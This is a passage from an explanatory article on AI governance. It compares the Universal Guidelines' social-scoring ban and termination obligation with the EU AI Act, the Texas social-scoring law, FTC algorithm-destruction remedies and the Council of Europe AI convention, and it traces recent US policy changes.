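The termination obligation has only a loose parallel in Goodman's observation that the Federal Trade Commission had sometimes forced companies to destroy algorithms, as in its cases against Cambridge Analytica and the photo app Everalbum. Those companies had obtained the underlying data unlawfully, so the remedy would not reach a lawfully built system that its operator could no longer control. The OECD came closer in May 2024, two months after the NTIA report, when it revised its principles to call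 for ways to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm.

### Bans in Europe and Texas

The EU AI Act's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, and one of them covers social scoring. Texas followed with the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, which includes a ban on social scoring by government bodies. Neither law matches the Universal Guidelines exactly:

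| | Universal Guidelines | EU AI Act | Texas law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | National governments | Public bodies and companies | State and local government bodies |
| Which scores | Any general-purpose score | Scores from behaviour or personal traits that lead to disproportionate or out-of-context harm | Much the same, plus scores that infringe legal rights |
| Enforcement | None | Fines on companies of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | State attorney general only |

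European legislators made the ban depend on how a score affects people. A government that kept a general-purpose score and never used it against anyone would violate the Guidelines but probably not the AI Act. But the Act also applies to companies, which the Public Voice had left to competition and regulation.

The Texas law binds state and local bodies, but it cannot bind the federal government, which is the only American government the Guidelines cover. Congress has passed no equivalent law, so the federal government is still free to do what the Guidelines prohibit, subject to the Constitution and privacy law.

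Several of the EU's other bans relate to CAIDP's concerns about surveillance. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras, and police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes. CAIDP had reprinted part of its review of US policy on the same page as its NTIA summary. The review raised concerns about federal agencies' use of technology from Clearview AI, a company known for scraping faces this way. It also noted that Facebook and the IRS had dropped facial recognition systems after protests, though no law required them to.

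### The treaty

CAIDP's request for an international treaty made more progress, at least for a while. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The United States signed it on 5 September, the day it opened for signature, less than six months after NTIA published eight recommendations that did not mention a treaty.

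The convention is weaker than the one CAIDP described. CAIDP wanted accountability across the public and private sectors, but each country that joins may either apply the convention's obligations to companies directly or take other measures to deal with them. The convention doesn't ban any use of AI. Its members must consider whether they need a ban or moratorium on uses they judge incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but they can decide against one.

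The United States has signed the convention but is not bound by its obligations until it ratifies, which it has not done. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and had not entered into force by the end of 2025. American policy had changed by then. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The administration has also decided to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. The United States had rejoined only in July 2023, a month after CAIDP asked NTIA to build on UNESCO's recommendation.
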